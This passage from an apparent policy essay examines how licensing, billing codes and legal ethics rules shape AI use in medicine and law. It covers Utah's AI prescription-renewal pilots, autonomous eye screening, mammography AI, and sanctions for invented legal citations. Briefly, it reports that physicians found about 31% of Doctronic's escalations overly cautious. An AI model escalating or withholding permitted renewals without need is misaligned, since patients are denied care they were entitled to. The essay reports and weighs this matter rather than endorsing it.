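| System recommended renewal | 72% | all cases | 72% |
| First physician agreed | 91% | recommended renewals | about 66% |
| First or second physician agreed | 97% | recommended renewals | about 70% |
| System escalated to a physician | 28% | all cases | 28% |
| Physician agreed with the escalation | 69% | escalated cases | about 19% |
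| Physician found it overly cautious | 31% | escalated cases | about 9% |

The first physician did not agree with 9% of the renewals the system recommended and wanted more information, such as a confirmatory laboratory result. A second physician then reviewed those cases and usually thought the request unnecessary. In about 2% of all cases, the system recommended a renewal that neither physician would approve on the information available.

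The 97% figure overstates the system's performance, because a renewal counts as appropriate if either of two physicians accepts it. Fierce Healthcare reports that the second physician saw the cases that the first had questioned. Second readers would probably have questioned some of the accepted cases too. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, gives a fairer comparison, reporting that the reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with one another. If so, 91% may be close to the highest score that any system or doctor could get on this test.

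The reviewers' agreement with the system is still weak evidence of safety. They were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each recommendation on information the system had collected. If the system failed to ask about a new symptom, the reviewer would see nothing new in the patient's history and agree.

Small samples also provide little evidence about rare harms. After about three months, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. If one renewal in 1,000 caused serious harm, the chance of seeing no such harm in 250 renewals would be 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 78%, so a clean record over 250 cases would be very weak evidence against that rate of harm. The office cautioned that it was too early for firm conclusions and that it did not yet have robust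 evidence of benefits.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, given how many escalations the physicians found overly cautious. The office said it welcomed overcaution in a new system and was in no hurry to reduce it. Tuning would make the existing figures less informative, because they describe the system before the change. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, had warned of this kind of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a tool after adoption with less scrutiny than it faced at the start. The state later listed her as a member of its healthcare AI advisory group.

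The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine physicians, wrote to the board on 25 June that agreement rates alone do not show that the system is safe to act independently. It urged the board to oppose unreviewed renewals until independent, peer-reviewed studies had tested whether the system misses significant problems or contributes to medication errors. Unlike the AMA's refusal to license AI as a physician, this position could change with evidence. But the college also asked for "appropriate physician oversight", which could be easy or impossible to provide, depending on what it means.

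The state has since made the first phase harder to complete. Under the original terms, all the drugs could advance together after 250 cases, so renewals of hay-fever tablets and statins could have counted toward advancing the blood thinners. Now each group of drugs needs 250 filled prescriptions of its own and the office's approval. The signed list has at least nine classes of drugs. If the groups follow those classes, physicians will have to review at least 2,250 renewals before the whole list can advance. The office also removed flecainide and butalbital, a barbiturate used in headache pills, from the list and started an independent evaluation.

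### From refills to first prescriptions

The FDA might have stopped the pilot where the board could not, because no state can waive federal law on medical devices. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's note, reports that the agency declined to comment early on and that it has in the past deferred to states on conduct they authorise. By July, Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports, the FDA had signalled that it did not plan to intervene, even though federal law technically does not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. The companies therefore depend on the FDA's choice not to intervene, which it could reverse without any change in the law.

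Utah kept adding pilots. Legion Health received a waiver to renew psychiatric drugs, and the Utah Department of Commerce requires the company's system to refer patients to a clinician at any sign of suicidality, mania or pregnancy. In October 2026 the state announced three more pilots. August AI will renew routine prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic-floor exercise plans. Nolla Health's system goes furthest because it can write initial prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the service costs from $4.99 a month. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) notes that all three systems could eventually operate without human review.

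ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the three stages of Nolla's pilot. For the first 100 patients, physicians approve every prescription before it is issued. For the next 500, the system prescribes on its own and physicians check its decisions daily. After that, they check a weekly sample. Unlike Doctronic's original agreement, this pilot sets a standard the system must meet. Physicians must agree with its decisions at least 95% of the time, and it must never miss a condition that should have stopped it from prescribing.

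Nolla's system can start a treatment, whereas Doctronic's could only renew one. Starting a treatment takes more clinical judgment, but Nolla's pilot is probably the safer of the two, because a wrong acne cream usually does far less damage than a wrongly renewed blood thinner. Nolla's system may choose only among mild creams and gels for adults, and it excludes pregnant patients and severe cases.

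The state also brought in more of the medical establishment. The board now has a working group that meets regularly with the AI office, and Nolla worked with the board before its launch. Outside evaluators approved by the office will review new proposals, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026), which also reported the October pilots. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two of the state's big health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also joined. Their participation makes it harder to describe the dispute as doctors against a technology company.

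In August, seven months after the announcement, Doctronic's pilot was still in its first phase, so no renewal had yet gone to a pharmacy without a physician's approval. The pilot's initial term ran until October 2026, and the office said continuing it would require a new decision.

### Who held the veto

Utah's sandbox law gives the head of the relevant agency a veto, because no agreement can start without that person's signature. For medicine, that person is the director of the licensing division, which the medical board only advises. In a state where the medical board issues licences itself, the same wording would probably have required the board's consent. The board's weakness therefore came as much from how Utah organises medical licensing as from any public loss of faith in doctors.

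Two officials agreed not to enforce parts of the licensing requirement against one company, which is much easier than persuading a legislature to repeal it. Such exceptions tend to multiply, because competitors want the same waiver. The office's slides for the board mention about 40 new proposals.

The board did have influence. Its members helped get drugs removed or restricted, though pharmacists raised some of the same concerns, so the board was not solely responsible for those changes. Officials also consulted it on later pilots. The office listened at least partly because it needed clinical expertise.

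Physicians' cooperation was even more necessary, because every AI prescription in the pilots has to carry a licensed physician's name. A medical board with its own power to discipline doctors could have made them afraid to lend their names. In Utah the division held that power, and before the board knew about the pilot, the division had agreed not to use it against the physicians named as Doctronic's prescribers.

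## How payment rules let a machine diagnose alone, or stop it

Doctronic charges patients $4 for a renewal, which most people can pay without insurance. Most American medical care costs far more, and an insurer pays for it. Before an insurer pays, the service usually needs a billing code, a price and a decision that the patient's plan covers it. A machine that regulators allow to diagnose alone can still fail commercially if it lacks any one of these.

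### From a code to a fee

A billing code identifies a medical service for payment. Most US codes belong to Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), a set of more than 11,000 codes that the AMA owns. A company or medical society that wants a new code applies to the CPT Editorial Panel, which the AMA convenes. Most AI services first get a temporary Category III code, which lets the panel gather data on how well they work and how often physicians use them. A Category I code requires stronger evidence, including peer-reviewed publications on safety and effectiveness, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*.

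The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, Medicare, then sets the price. Its *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule* (2026) describes the calculation. CMS assigns relative value units for the physician's work, for practice expenses such as staff and equipment, and for malpractice costs. It adjusts these for local prices, adds them up and multiplies the total by a dollar amount called the conversion factor. Another committee convened by the AMA, known as the RUC, surveys physicians and recommends the units. CMS makes the final decision but generally accepts the committee's advice, according to *CMS Issues CY 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule* (Hananoki, Bucshon and Franco, 2026).

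*New Medicare rule will cut pay for doctors* (Blake, 2026) reports that the conversion factor, the dollar amount Medicare pays per unit, will fall for most physicians from about $33.40 in 2026 to $32.63 in 2027. Suppose reading a certain scan is worth 1.5 units, of which 1.0 is for the physician's work. Ignoring local adjustments, Medicare would pay about $48.95 in 2027. If software read the scan instead and the other costs stayed the same, Medicare would no longer pay the 1.0 unit for physician work, and the payment would fall to about $16.32, however accurate the software was.

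The law firm WSGR describes a mismatch between AI and the fee schedule. Much of AI's value comes from reducing or replacing a physician's interpretation, but physician work is the largest factor in payment. The payment formula predates machines that can diagnose alone, so it wasn't designed to stop them. It still favours assistive AI, because a physician who interprets the software's output can bill for the work as before.

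An insurer doesn't have to pay for a service just because it has a code and a price. Medicare covers only services within a benefit Congress has created, and it generally requires them to be reasonable and necessary for the patient. The regional contractors that process Medicare claims make many of these coverage decisions, and they set the price where CMS has set no national one. Private insurers make their own coverage decisions and negotiate their own prices, often using Medicare's relative values as a starting point.

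Federal rules make CPT the standard for describing physicians' services on electronic claims, so private insurers use it too. A developer can get FDA clearance without asking any association of physicians, but to collect from most insurers it needs a code from a panel that the AMA convenes. The AMA's control over AI revenue has limits, because CMS can create its own codes and a company can sell directly to patients, as Doctronic does, though this is much easier with a cheap service than an expensive one.

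### What CPT counts as autonomous

CPT sorts medical AI into three categories and divides the autonomous category into three levels. The table summarises the current definitions in the AMA's *CPT Appendix S*.

| Category | What the software produces | What a physician or other qualified professional does |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Clinically relevant data, without a score or a conclusion | Interprets the data and writes the report |
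| Augmentative | A new measure, such as a risk score, without a conclusion | Uses the measure in diagnosis or treatment |
| Autonomous, Level I | A diagnosis or a recommended treatment | Accepts or rejects it |
| Autonomous, Level II | A treatment decision that is about to take effect | Has a reasonable opportunity to stop it |
| Autonomous, Level III | Treatment that starts automatically | Oversees the results and intervenes if necessary |

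CPT defines autonomy broadly. At Level I, the software interprets the data alone, but a physician still decides what to do about its conclusion. At Levels II and III, treatment can go ahead even if the physician does nothing.

A committee of the CPT panel began revising these definitions in 2025. According to HLC's *A changing paradigm of procedure coding for software-based services*, the committee also proposed a separate coding framework for AI, called "Clinically Meaningful Algorithmic Analysis". The panel accepted the revised definitions in May 2026, and they take effect with the 2027 code set. The new definitions classify software by its output and the role of that output in care, whereas the earlier version referred to the work the machine performs. According to the AMA, applicants had found the boundary between assistive and augmentative software particularly unclear. The distinction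 affects revenue because a developer whose software produces a distinct, clinically useful measure has a better case for its own code.

The revision also changed the physician's role at Level III. Under the earlier text, the AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures*, the software began treatment and a physician had to act to contest it. The new text requires physicians or other qualified professionals to oversee the treatment and review the software's performance. There is a good medical reason for this, since software that adjusts insulin may make many small decisions that each look reasonable while the patient's blood sugar slowly drifts out of range. But the change also gives a professional a continuing job in the most autonomous class of AI, and it fits the AMA's wider position that a physician should direct such tools.

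The panel has accepted 43 codes that use these categories, up from one in 2021, counting codes due to take effect as late as 2028. The panel is therefore letting AI into the code set. But a code only makes it possible to bill for a service and doesn't show that anyone does.

### An eye examination without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and cause blindness. Treatment works best before patients notice a loss of sight, so they need regular eye examinations, which many miss. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, lets a primary care clinic screen for this damage. A staff member photographs the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in a year. No physician interprets the photographs. In 2018, IDx-DR became the first autonomous diagnostic AI system that the FDA authorised.

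Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) report the trial behind that decision in *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care Offices*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinal disease at ten primary care sites, where ordinary clinic staff operated the camera after brief training. For comparison, specialist photographers took more detailed images, and an outside reading centre graded them without seeing the software's results. In total, 819 participants had complete data.

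The software identified 87.2% of people with more than mild disease (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without such disease (its specificity). The investigators had set targets in advance of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the system, a serious conflict of interest, but the advance targets and the outside graders left little room for the conflict to affect the result.

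Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients and 100 of them have the disease. At these rates, the software would correctly refer about 87 of the 100 and miss 13. It would also refer about 84 of the 900 healthy patients, so nearly half of its referrals would be unnecessary. An eye specialist will catch the unnecessary referrals, but nobody routinely checks the patients the software clears. The main risk of autonomy therefore falls on the 13 missed patients, who may wait a year for another screening.

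Without AI screening, many patients would have no eye examination. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Increases Screening and Follow-Up for Diabetic Retinopathy in Youth*, Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes either to an AI examination during a clinic visit or to the usual referral to an eye specialist. Within six months, everyone in the AI group had completed an examination, compared with 22% of those referred. A somewhat less sensitive test can find more disease if many more people take it. The FDA has since cleared competing systems, including one that works with a handheld camera.

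CPT code 92229, which covers retinal imaging with autonomous analysis at the point of care, took effect in 2021. The physicians' valuation committee recommended counting a $25 fee for each AI analysis as a direct cost of the service. According to WSGR, CMS refused and left the price to its regional contractors. For 2022, CMS set a national value by copying the one for code 92325, which covers modifying a contact lens, and this produced a payment of roughly $45. Neither code includes physician work, so the choice had some logic, but it was unrelated to how well the software detects disease.

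The AMA's panel created the code, and physicians on its valuation committee wanted Medicare to recognise a cost that the government would not. This is evidence against the idea that the AMA uses CPT to keep autonomous machines out. Physicians may still have been acting in their own interests, though. The clinic that owns the camera bills for the examination, so primary care practices gain a service they could not easily offer before. Eye specialists may lose some routine screening but gain patients who need treatment.

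Few clinics billed for AI that diagnoses diabetic eye disease in its early years. In *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (2023), Wu and colleagues searched a database of 11 billion claims from January 2018 to June 2023. Only two uses of AI had more than 10,000 claims: assessing coronary artery disease and diagnosing diabetic eye disease. Diabetic eye AI was therefore billed more than most medical AI, but still rarely compared with the tens of millions of Americans who have diabetes. The database did not include every claim, so the true number was higher, though hardly high enough to change that conclusion.

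The low payment is probably part of the reason. If the software cost a clinic $25 per use, as the committee assumed, a payment of $45 would leave $20 for the camera, staff time and arranging follow-up. A large clinic might manage on that, but a small practice with few diabetic patients would struggle to recover the price of the camera. Clinics also had to find room for the equipment and fit another task into a short visit, so a higher fee alone might not have led to wide use.

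### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Radiologists had a much better financial reason to adopt an earlier kind of AI, computer-aided detection (CAD). CAD marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and the radiologist decides whether any of them matter. The FDA approved the first system in 1998. Congress passed a law in 2000 that provided extra Medicare payment for CAD, and CMS increased the payment in 2002. By 2008, radiologists used CAD on 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

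Payment for computer-aided detection (CAD) began before the evidence on its performance was available. In *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, Fenton and colleagues (2007) studied 429,345 mammograms taken at 43 facilities between 1998 and 2002. After seven of the facilities introduced CAD, their overall accuracy got worse. Specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and the rate of biopsies rose by about 20%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but this change could have been due to chance.

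Fenton and colleagues had studied a few early users of software that read film mammograms, so their findings might not have applied to later uses of CAD. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, about 496,000 read with CAD and 130,000 read without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, and specificity was nearly identical. Radiologists who worked both ways missed more cancers when they used CAD. Lehman and colleagues estimated that CAD cost more than $400 million a year and found no benefit to women.

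CAD does not fit well with the idea that licensing protects clients, because radiologists adopted the tool before it was proven. They kept their fee for reading the mammogram, their practices collected another for CAD, and the software did not threaten their jurisdiction. But money wasn't the only plausible motive. An early study at one practice had found that CAD helped radiologists detect about a fifth more cancers, and a missed breast cancer is a common reason for a malpractice suit. A conscientious radiologist in 2002 could have bought the software for the sake of patients, though that defence was much weaker by 2015. In 2017, new mammography codes included CAD in the price of the examination and ended the separate fee.

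Payment doesn't explain all of the difference between CAD and diabetic eye screening. Radiologists could use CAD on images they already read, whereas LumineticsCore required primary care clinics to buy a camera and take on a new kind of examination. Still, Medicare spent heavily for years on CAD, which left the physician's role intact and did not help patients, while LumineticsCore, which was better tested and replaced the physician's interpretation, earned little.

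Newer AI for mammography performs much better than CAD did. A Swedish trial called MASAI randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without (Hernström and colleagues, 2025, *Screening Performance and Characteristics of Breast Cancer Detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence Trial*). False positives barely increased, and radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do. The extra cancers could simply have been harmless ones, so the trial also counted interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without (Gommers and colleagues, 2026), so the AI is unlikely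 to have saved work by missing dangerous tumours.

American insurers could not easily get the same savings. In the United States one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to drop. To save a similar amount of radiologists' time, the software would have to clear some mammograms alone, and the fee schedule would then pay nothing for physician work on them.

### The AMA's terms for paying for AI

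The AMA's 2019 policy, H-480.939, in the text that Tyroch reprints, supports paying for clinical AI only if it is validated and backed by high-quality evidence. CAD could not have met these conditions on the results from 2007 and 2015. LumineticsCore had a stronger case for meeting them when the AMA adopted the policy.

The system must also align with "clinical decision-making that is familiar to physicians". Software that checks a photograph of the eye for the same signs of disease as an eye specialist would presumably qualifies. Software that estimates the risk of a heart attack from the same photograph might not, even if trials showed that it saved lives, because no physician makes decisions that way. The condition is useful when familiarity lets a physician spot an error, but it would harm patients if insurers used it to reject a system with excellent evidence because its method was new.

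The policy also calls for payers to cover AI only if it complies with state laws on medical practice and licensure. If payers followed the AMA, a state that forbids a machine to practise would also cut off its insurance income. Other terms are easier to defend as good for patients. Under the policy, payers should refuse to cover any system whose contract stops users from disclosing flaws or injuries, and should make AI affordable for small practices as well as large institutions.

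The AMA opposes mandates to use AI, and it opposes imposing the costs of AI on physicians without paying them enough to cover those costs. A ban on mandates can be sensible. An insurer that had required CAD in 2005, for example, would have required worse medicine. But the AMA's opposition to mandates has no time limit. It says physicians should not be penalized for avoiding AI while the evidence and standards of care are "in flux", but its objection to mandates would continue after they had settled. If a system eventually proved clearly safer than an unaided physician, the AMA would still object to an insurer paying only physicians who used it. Even if insurers could not require the system, courts might in effect do so by treating the failure to use it as a breach of the standard of care.

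### Federal proposals

CMS has begun to treat clinical software as a separate category in Medicare. In July 2026 it proposed the term "Software as a Medical Service" for software that supports clinical decisions through algorithmic analysis. The main changes would affect hospital outpatient departments, where Medicare groups services with similar costs and pays a set rate for each group. CMS proposed to label 36 existing codes as software services, including autonomous retinal imaging, and to move 21 of them into groups for new technology, at rates close to those for 2026.

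Discoveries in Health Policy's *The 2027 OPPS Proposed Rule* (2026) calls the arrangement a holding pen because CMS had not yet decided how to value software in the long run. The agency asked, for instance, whether to cut the rate when a hospital bills for software and another procedure together, which matters a great deal for tools that analyse an image the hospital has just taken. CMS was also wary of vendors' per-use fees, which may reflect a real cost but may also create an incentive for unnecessary use, as there was with CAD.

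The July proposal for physicians' offices was more modest. CMS adopted the new term, asked whether it should pay for software consistently across settings, and proposed to let contractors price certain analyses that it no longer considered laboratory tests. It also proposed to give physicians credit for using AI in a programme that adjusts their Medicare payments by performance. This would not require physicians to use AI, but it would make refusing slightly more costly. CMS finalised both annual rules in early November 2026, so the July texts show what it intended, but the terms that apply from January may differ.

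A more generous plan, the Health Tech Investment Act, would place AI services delivered through FDA-cleared or approved devices in new-technology payment groups for at least five years, at rates based on manufacturers' cost data. WSGR reported in July 2026 that neither the Senate nor the House version had left committee. Five years of stable payment would give developers a reason to run expensive trials. It could also repeat what happened with CAD, by setting a price before anyone knows whether a product helps patients and making that price hard to withdraw.

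CMS is testing a different approach for chronic diseases, the ACCESS model, in which organisations that use technology to care for patients receive regular payments but earn the full amount only if patients meet measurable health goals. A payer that pays for controlled blood pressure has less need to count the minutes a physician spent on it, so the model would remove much of the fee schedule's bias towards human work. It is close to the arrangement Arrow imagined, in which a patient pays only for results. Paying for results suits blood pressure, which a clinic can measure within months, better than cancer screening, where the benefit may take years to appear.

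The AMA's position in the payment system is also less secure than it was. In its July proposal, CMS called the association's surveys "ultimately unreliable surveys with low response rates" and said it was moving its estimates of practice expenses towards data it could audit. It also asked for alternatives to CPT coding and to the physicians' valuation committee. CRD's *CY 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule Summary* describes CMS's plans to replace some CPT codes with its own codes as a further sign of a possible move away from both CPT and the committee.

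If CMS wrote its own codes for AI, developers could reach Medicare without going through a professional body's panel. Private insurers might follow, since many already borrow Medicare's methods. But developers would not necessarily earn more. For autonomous eye screening, the physicians' committee recommended the $25 fee and CMS rejected it.

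## Lawyers, unauthorized practice and the duty to check the machine

A law firm can charge for work done with AI without a billing code or an insurer's approval, but two other rules keep people in charge. Only a licensed lawyer may practise law, and a lawyer answers personally for everything they file in court, whoever or whatever wrote it. In the United States, each state's highest court generally controls who may practise and adopts the conduct rules for lawyers. Most states base those rules on a model by the American Bar Association (ABA), the country's largest association of lawyers. Judges, nearly all of whom are lawyers, therefore have the kind of power over legal practice that Utah's medical board lacked over medicine.

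### How much a lawyer has to check

In July 2024 the ABA's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512, its first on generative AI. The opinion interprets the ABA's model rules and binds nobody directly, but state bars have followed it closely. The duty of competence requires lawyers to have a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and cannot do, and they may not leave advising clients to the tool. The duty of supervision requires managers to set policies on AI and train their staff. The duty of candour requires lawyers to review the analysis and citations in anything that goes to a court and to correct false statements already made to it. The opinion also limits what lawyers may charge for AI-assisted work.

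How much checking the duty of competence requires depends on the tool and the task. The opinion says that a tool designed for legal practice "may require less independent verification or review", particularly if the lawyer has used it before and has reason to rely on it. For example, a lawyer using a tool to summarize many long contracts may test it on some of them and, if those summaries are accurate, need not read all the rest.

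National Law Review's *American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) attacks this allowance, which Mississippi's bar copied word for word. It argues that a lawyer's experience with a tool last week is a poor guide to how it works now, because its maker keeps changing it. It adds that Opinion 512 itself cites a Stanford study in which specialised legal research tools hallucinated (produced false information) 17% to 33% of the time. Those tests date from 2024, and the tools have improved since. In October 2025 the evaluation company Vals AI found that several AI research products, including ChatGPT, scored higher than the lawyers it compared them with. But UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2026 federal appeals decision, *United States v. Farris*, as evidence that specialised tools still hallucinate.

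The criticism is weaker for court filings than it first appears, because the duty of candour requires lawyers to check citations whatever tool they used. It is stronger for the contracts. Suppose a lawyer checks a random 50 of 500 summaries and finds no mistakes. A tool that gets 5.8% of summaries wrong would still pass that test one time in 20, and at that rate about 26 of the remaining 450 summaries would contain an error. That may be acceptable if the client wants a rough picture of its office leases, but not if one missed clause could make a merger fail. However, requiring the lawyer to read all 500 contracts would remove most of the reason to use the tool.

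Opinion 512 also suggests that the duty of competence, which now requires lawyers to check AI output, may eventually require them to use generative AI for certain tasks. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026) predicts that the technology will become "an actual standard of basic competence". The AMA, by contrast, opposes any requirement that physicians use AI. The lawyers' position is easier to reconcile with protecting clients, since a client doesn't benefit when a lawyer misses a precedent that a machine would have found.

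The Oregon State Bar adopted the ABA's approach in 2025. Its *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026) considers whether lawyers may use chatbots that talk to the public on a law firm's behalf, and answers "Yes, qualified."

California is stricter, especially about agentic AI. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) requires more oversight as a system becomes more autonomous. Lawyers may not let an agent file documents, communicate with a court or give legal advice without meaningful supervision and review. The guidance also says that competence requires keeping control of strategy as well as catching invented cases. An agent that decides which issues to pursue first may shape the strategy before the lawyer looks at anything. The state's supreme court had asked the bar to consider adding such principles to its binding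 conduct rules. LawSites' *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026) describes the resulting proposal, which is stricter than the ABA's opinion.

### California bans delegation

California's legislature also passed Senate Bill 574, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), an attorney "shall not delegate the practice of law to generative artificial intelligence". Attorneys who use AI must take reasonable steps to verify its output, keep confidential information out of systems that others can access, and tell the court when they have used AI on a document they submit. Arbitrators may not delegate any part of their decision-making to generative AI.

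This is a firmer rule than anything the AMA has adopted for medicine, but the law does not define "delegate" or "practice of law". Fraser (2026) notes in *California SB 574* that California courts have struggled to define "practice of law" for a century. They have counted giving advice and drafting contracts as legal practice, though paralegals routinely write first drafts. Fraser, a practising lawyer who wrote before the bill passed, worried that the ban could cover AI drafting and research even when a lawyer reviews the result. The law firm Holland & Knight reads the law more narrowly, as Carolino (2026) reports in *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use*. The firm says AI may help with research, drafting and similar work as long as the attorney remains responsible for the judgment behind it.

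Holland & Knight's reading is more plausible, because the law also regulates attorneys who use AI "to assist in the practice of law", and those provisions would have little purpose if the ban covered all such help. But on that reading the ban adds little to the duties lawyers already had. A lawyer delegates the work by signing whatever the machine produces without careful review, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether this has happened unless something goes wrong.

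The rule on citations is easier to enforce. A responsible attorney must have "personally verified" every citation in a paper filed in a California court, whether an AI or a junior colleague supplied it. An earlier version required the attorney to have "personally read and verified" each one. According to Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances*, legislators removed the reading requirement and let any responsible attorney do the checking, not only the one submitting the document. An attorney might now argue that it is enough to run a program that confirms each case exists. Holland & Knight advises that the check may also have to establish that the case is still good law and supports the point.

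The penalty also has a large gap. The legislature put the citation rule into an existing section on sanctions, which gives a lawyer 21 days to withdraw or correct a challenged paper. A lawyer caught citing an invented case can therefore avoid a sanction under that section by fixing the filing in time, even when it was the judge who noticed. The State Bar could still discipline the lawyer.

### Sanctions for invented cases

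The best-known American case is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which two New York lawyers suing an airline submitted a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers stood by the decisions after the court questioned whether they existed. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000 and made them write to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions.

Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, recalls expecting the publicity to keep lawyers from making the same mistake. It didn't, and judges have since imposed heavier penalties. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), two large firms had to pay about $31,000 after lawyers relied on an outline produced with several AI tools, some made for legal research. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She reasoned that if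 fines and embarrassment worked, there would not be so many earlier cases to cite. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery, a federal court dismissed the claims of the party whose lawyers had filed briefs citing invented cases, and the fines and opponents' legal fees came to more than $100,000. Dismissal is a severe deterrent, but it also punishes a client who may have had no way to check the brief.

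England's High Court gave a broader warning in June 2025 in *Ayinde*, which covered two cases heard together. In one, a claim about housing for a homeless man, a barrister had cited five cases that did not exist. In the other, a solicitor had relied on his client's legal research, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited were fictitious. The court said that lawyers who file false material could face contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, a police investigation for perverting the course of justice, which carries a maximum sentence of life. It chose instead to refer the lawyers in both cases to their regulators. It also held that guidance alone was not enough, and told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps to make lawyers follow it.

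Many penalties are still light. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who wrote that ignorance of AI's risks was no longer an excuse, fined the lawyer $1,000, ordered a three-hour course and granted part of the lawyer's motion anyway. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who keeps a database of such cases, told AFP that a lawyer's credibility may be "in tatters" while the client still wins on the merits. Losing credibility is a peer sanction, and it may harm a lawyer who appears before the same judges every month more than the fine does.

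Charlotin's database listed 206 cases on 10 July 2025, according to MPR News (2025). The blog post *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) gives 1,545 on 4 June 2026, and Vaquill AI (2026) gives 2,184 on 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 were in the United States. These are running totals, which would grow even if lawyers were becoming more careful, so the tenfold rise in 15 months doesn't prove that sanctions fail to deter. The database gained about four cases a day between the first two dates and about five a day between the last two, an increase of roughly a quarter.

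Growth in the use of AI could easily account for that. Vaquill AI notes that 30% of respondents to the ABA's 2024 technology survey reported using AI. Heidrick, in an article for the District of Columbia's bar, gives a later figure of 58% for firms with more than 20 lawyers. Because the two figures measure different things, we can't use them to work out how many errors lawyers make per use, and that rate may well have fallen. The database is also an imperfect measure of lawyers' errors. It includes people who represent themselves, whom no bar can discipline. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that it generally covers only cases in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. Judges and opponents will also find more fakes once they have learned to look for them.

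The counts show that sanctions have not come close to ending the problem, though not that they have failed. One likely reason is that few lawyers file an invented case on purpose. Most trust a fluent answer and skip a tedious check, which is a form of automation bias. A larger fine has little effect on someone who doesn't realise they are taking a risk. Software that checks references may do more, and Charlotin himself offers such a tool.

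Even if AI stopped inventing cases, lawyers could still miss arguments by leaving the thinking to it. Under Rule 11 of the federal civil procedure rules, a lawyer's signature certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into a filing's claims. Conley (2025) argues that courts can use the rule against a lawyer who relies blindly on fake cases but are much less likely to use it against one who lets AI do the thinking and misses a creative argument. A fake citation is easy to prove, but nobody can look up the argument a better lawyer would have made, and the client will probably never know about it. As AI invents fewer cases, judges will lose the most visible sign that a lawyer didn't do the work.

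### When a chatbot practises law

The rule against unauthorized practice is newer than it may seem. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) notes that New Hampshire opened legal practice to every citizen over 21 in 1842 and that Indiana's 1851 constitution opened it to every voter. Illinois was stricter. Its supreme court rejected a document signed by an unlicensed agent in 1841, and described the licensing rule as protection against the "unskillfulness of pretenders". Lawyers began to face competition from corporations in the late nineteenth century, and Illinois banned corporations from providing legal services in 1917.

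DoNotPay, a company that began with a chatbot for contesting parking tickets, came into conflict with the rule in January 2023. Its founder, Joshua Browder, planned to have a defendant in traffic court wear an earpiece and repeat whatever an AI told them to say. He abandoned the plan after, by his account, state bar officials threatened him with prosecution and jail. The objection was that the AI had no licence, so nobody had to show that it would give bad advice.

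The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, later pursued DoNotPay on other grounds. It alleged that the company had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its output matched a human lawyer's. A final order in early 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers and stop claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. Good test results could satisfy the evidence requirement even if the company employed no lawyers. Arrow's account of licensing supports a similar approach once buyers can reliably judge quality, though the FTC acted only after customers had paid.

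Private plaintiffs have also sued. The law firm MillerKing accused DoNotPay of practising law without a licence, but the court dismissed the case for lack of standing, meaning the firm had not shown an injury the court could address.

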